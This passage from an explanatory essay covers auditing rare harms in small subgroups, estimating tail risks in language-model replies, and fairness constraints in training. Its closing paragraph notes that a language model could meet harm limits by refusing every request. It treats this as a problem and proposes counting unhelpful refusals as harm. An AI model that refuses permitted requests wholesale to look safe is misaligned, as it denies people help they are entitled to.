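| Prompts from the subgroup | Standard error | Random prompts needed to obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 10,000 |
| 500 | 1.0 points | 50,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 200,000 |

An auditor who can test 10,000 prompts could take 2,000 from the subgroup and 8,000 from everyone else. The auditor can then estimate the overall rate by weighting the subgroup's rate at 1% and the other rate at 99%, with a standard error of 0.11 points instead of 0.10. This works only if the auditor knows how to find members of the subgroup.

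Harm can also be rare among the possible replies to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that changes the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, samples replies from that version, and weights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe version. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each occurrence gets a weight of 0.0002, and the weighted average is the correct rate of 0.0001. A few dozen samples could give a good estimate, whereas the original model would need about 10,000 attempts to produce the reply once.

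Testing many subgroups creates false alarms. Suppose an auditor flags any subgroup with at least four harmful replies in 100. A subgroup with the ordinary 1% rate of harmful replies reaches this threshold 1.8% of the time, so an audit of 1,000 such subgroups would flag about 18 by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to eight. The test would then detect a subgroup with a true rate of 5% only 13% of the time, down from 74% with the threshold of four.

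A two-stage audit avoids most of this loss. The auditor flags subgroups at the lower threshold and then collects 2,000 new prompts from each. With about 20 flagged subgroups, this takes 40,000 prompts. In the second stage, the model would give about 20 harmful replies to an ordinary subgroup and about 100 to the harmed one, a difference that is easy to detect. The prompts must be new because a subgroup picked for its high harm rate will tend to look worse than it is in the data used to pick it. For the same reason, Kearns and colleagues criticise searching all possible subgroups.

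### Objections to protecting small subgroups

Stronger protection often makes a system less useful. The RAD versions with CVaR, single-quantile and linear weights all scored lower than Safe RLHF for helpfulness, and the constraints on the crime data raised the error rate from 15% to 21%. But RAD with exponential weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF, and the positive-part penalty that Peng and colleagues tested came with higher helpfulness scores. Where a trade-off remains, a medical service has better reason to accept it than a tool for casual conversation, because the stakes are higher.

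Some sets of limits are impossible to satisfy. A pruned network may lack the capacity to keep every group's accuracy loss the same, and a classifier may be unable to meet hundreds of overlapping constraints at once. The multipliers then keep rising, and the model may lose a lot of accuracy without meeting the limits. Hashemizadeh and colleagues allow a tolerance for this reason, while Narasimhan and colleagues accept approximate solutions. Either choice makes training workable, but some groups may remain above their limits. The developer should report which ones. Removing the smallest groups from the list also makes the problem easier, but it leaves out the people who most needed the limits' protection.

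Another objection is that a system can reach equality by making some people worse off and no one better off. If two groups have error rates of 10% and 20%, raising the lower rate to 20% satisfies a rule that requires equal rates. Kearns and colleagues use this possibility to show that their constraints always have a solution, since a classifier that rejects everyone treats all subgroups equally.

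The objection applies to equality constraints and to limits relative to the average. Hashemizadeh and colleagues limit only above-average losses, but a group's excess loss also shrinks when everyone else's accuracy falls. Making other groups worse off does not improve a worst-group objective or help meet a CVaR limit on absolute harm. Li and colleagues connect their approach to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle judges an arrangement by how well the worst-off group does. In the example, that principle favours lowering the 20% rate and gives no reason to raise the 10% rate.

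A language model could still meet any limit on harmful replies by refusing every request. To prevent this, unhelpful refusals must also count as harm or have their own limit, as they did in the Han experiment. Refusals can also fall mainly on one group, so a separate limit on them needs the same protection for small subgroups as the limit on harmful replies.
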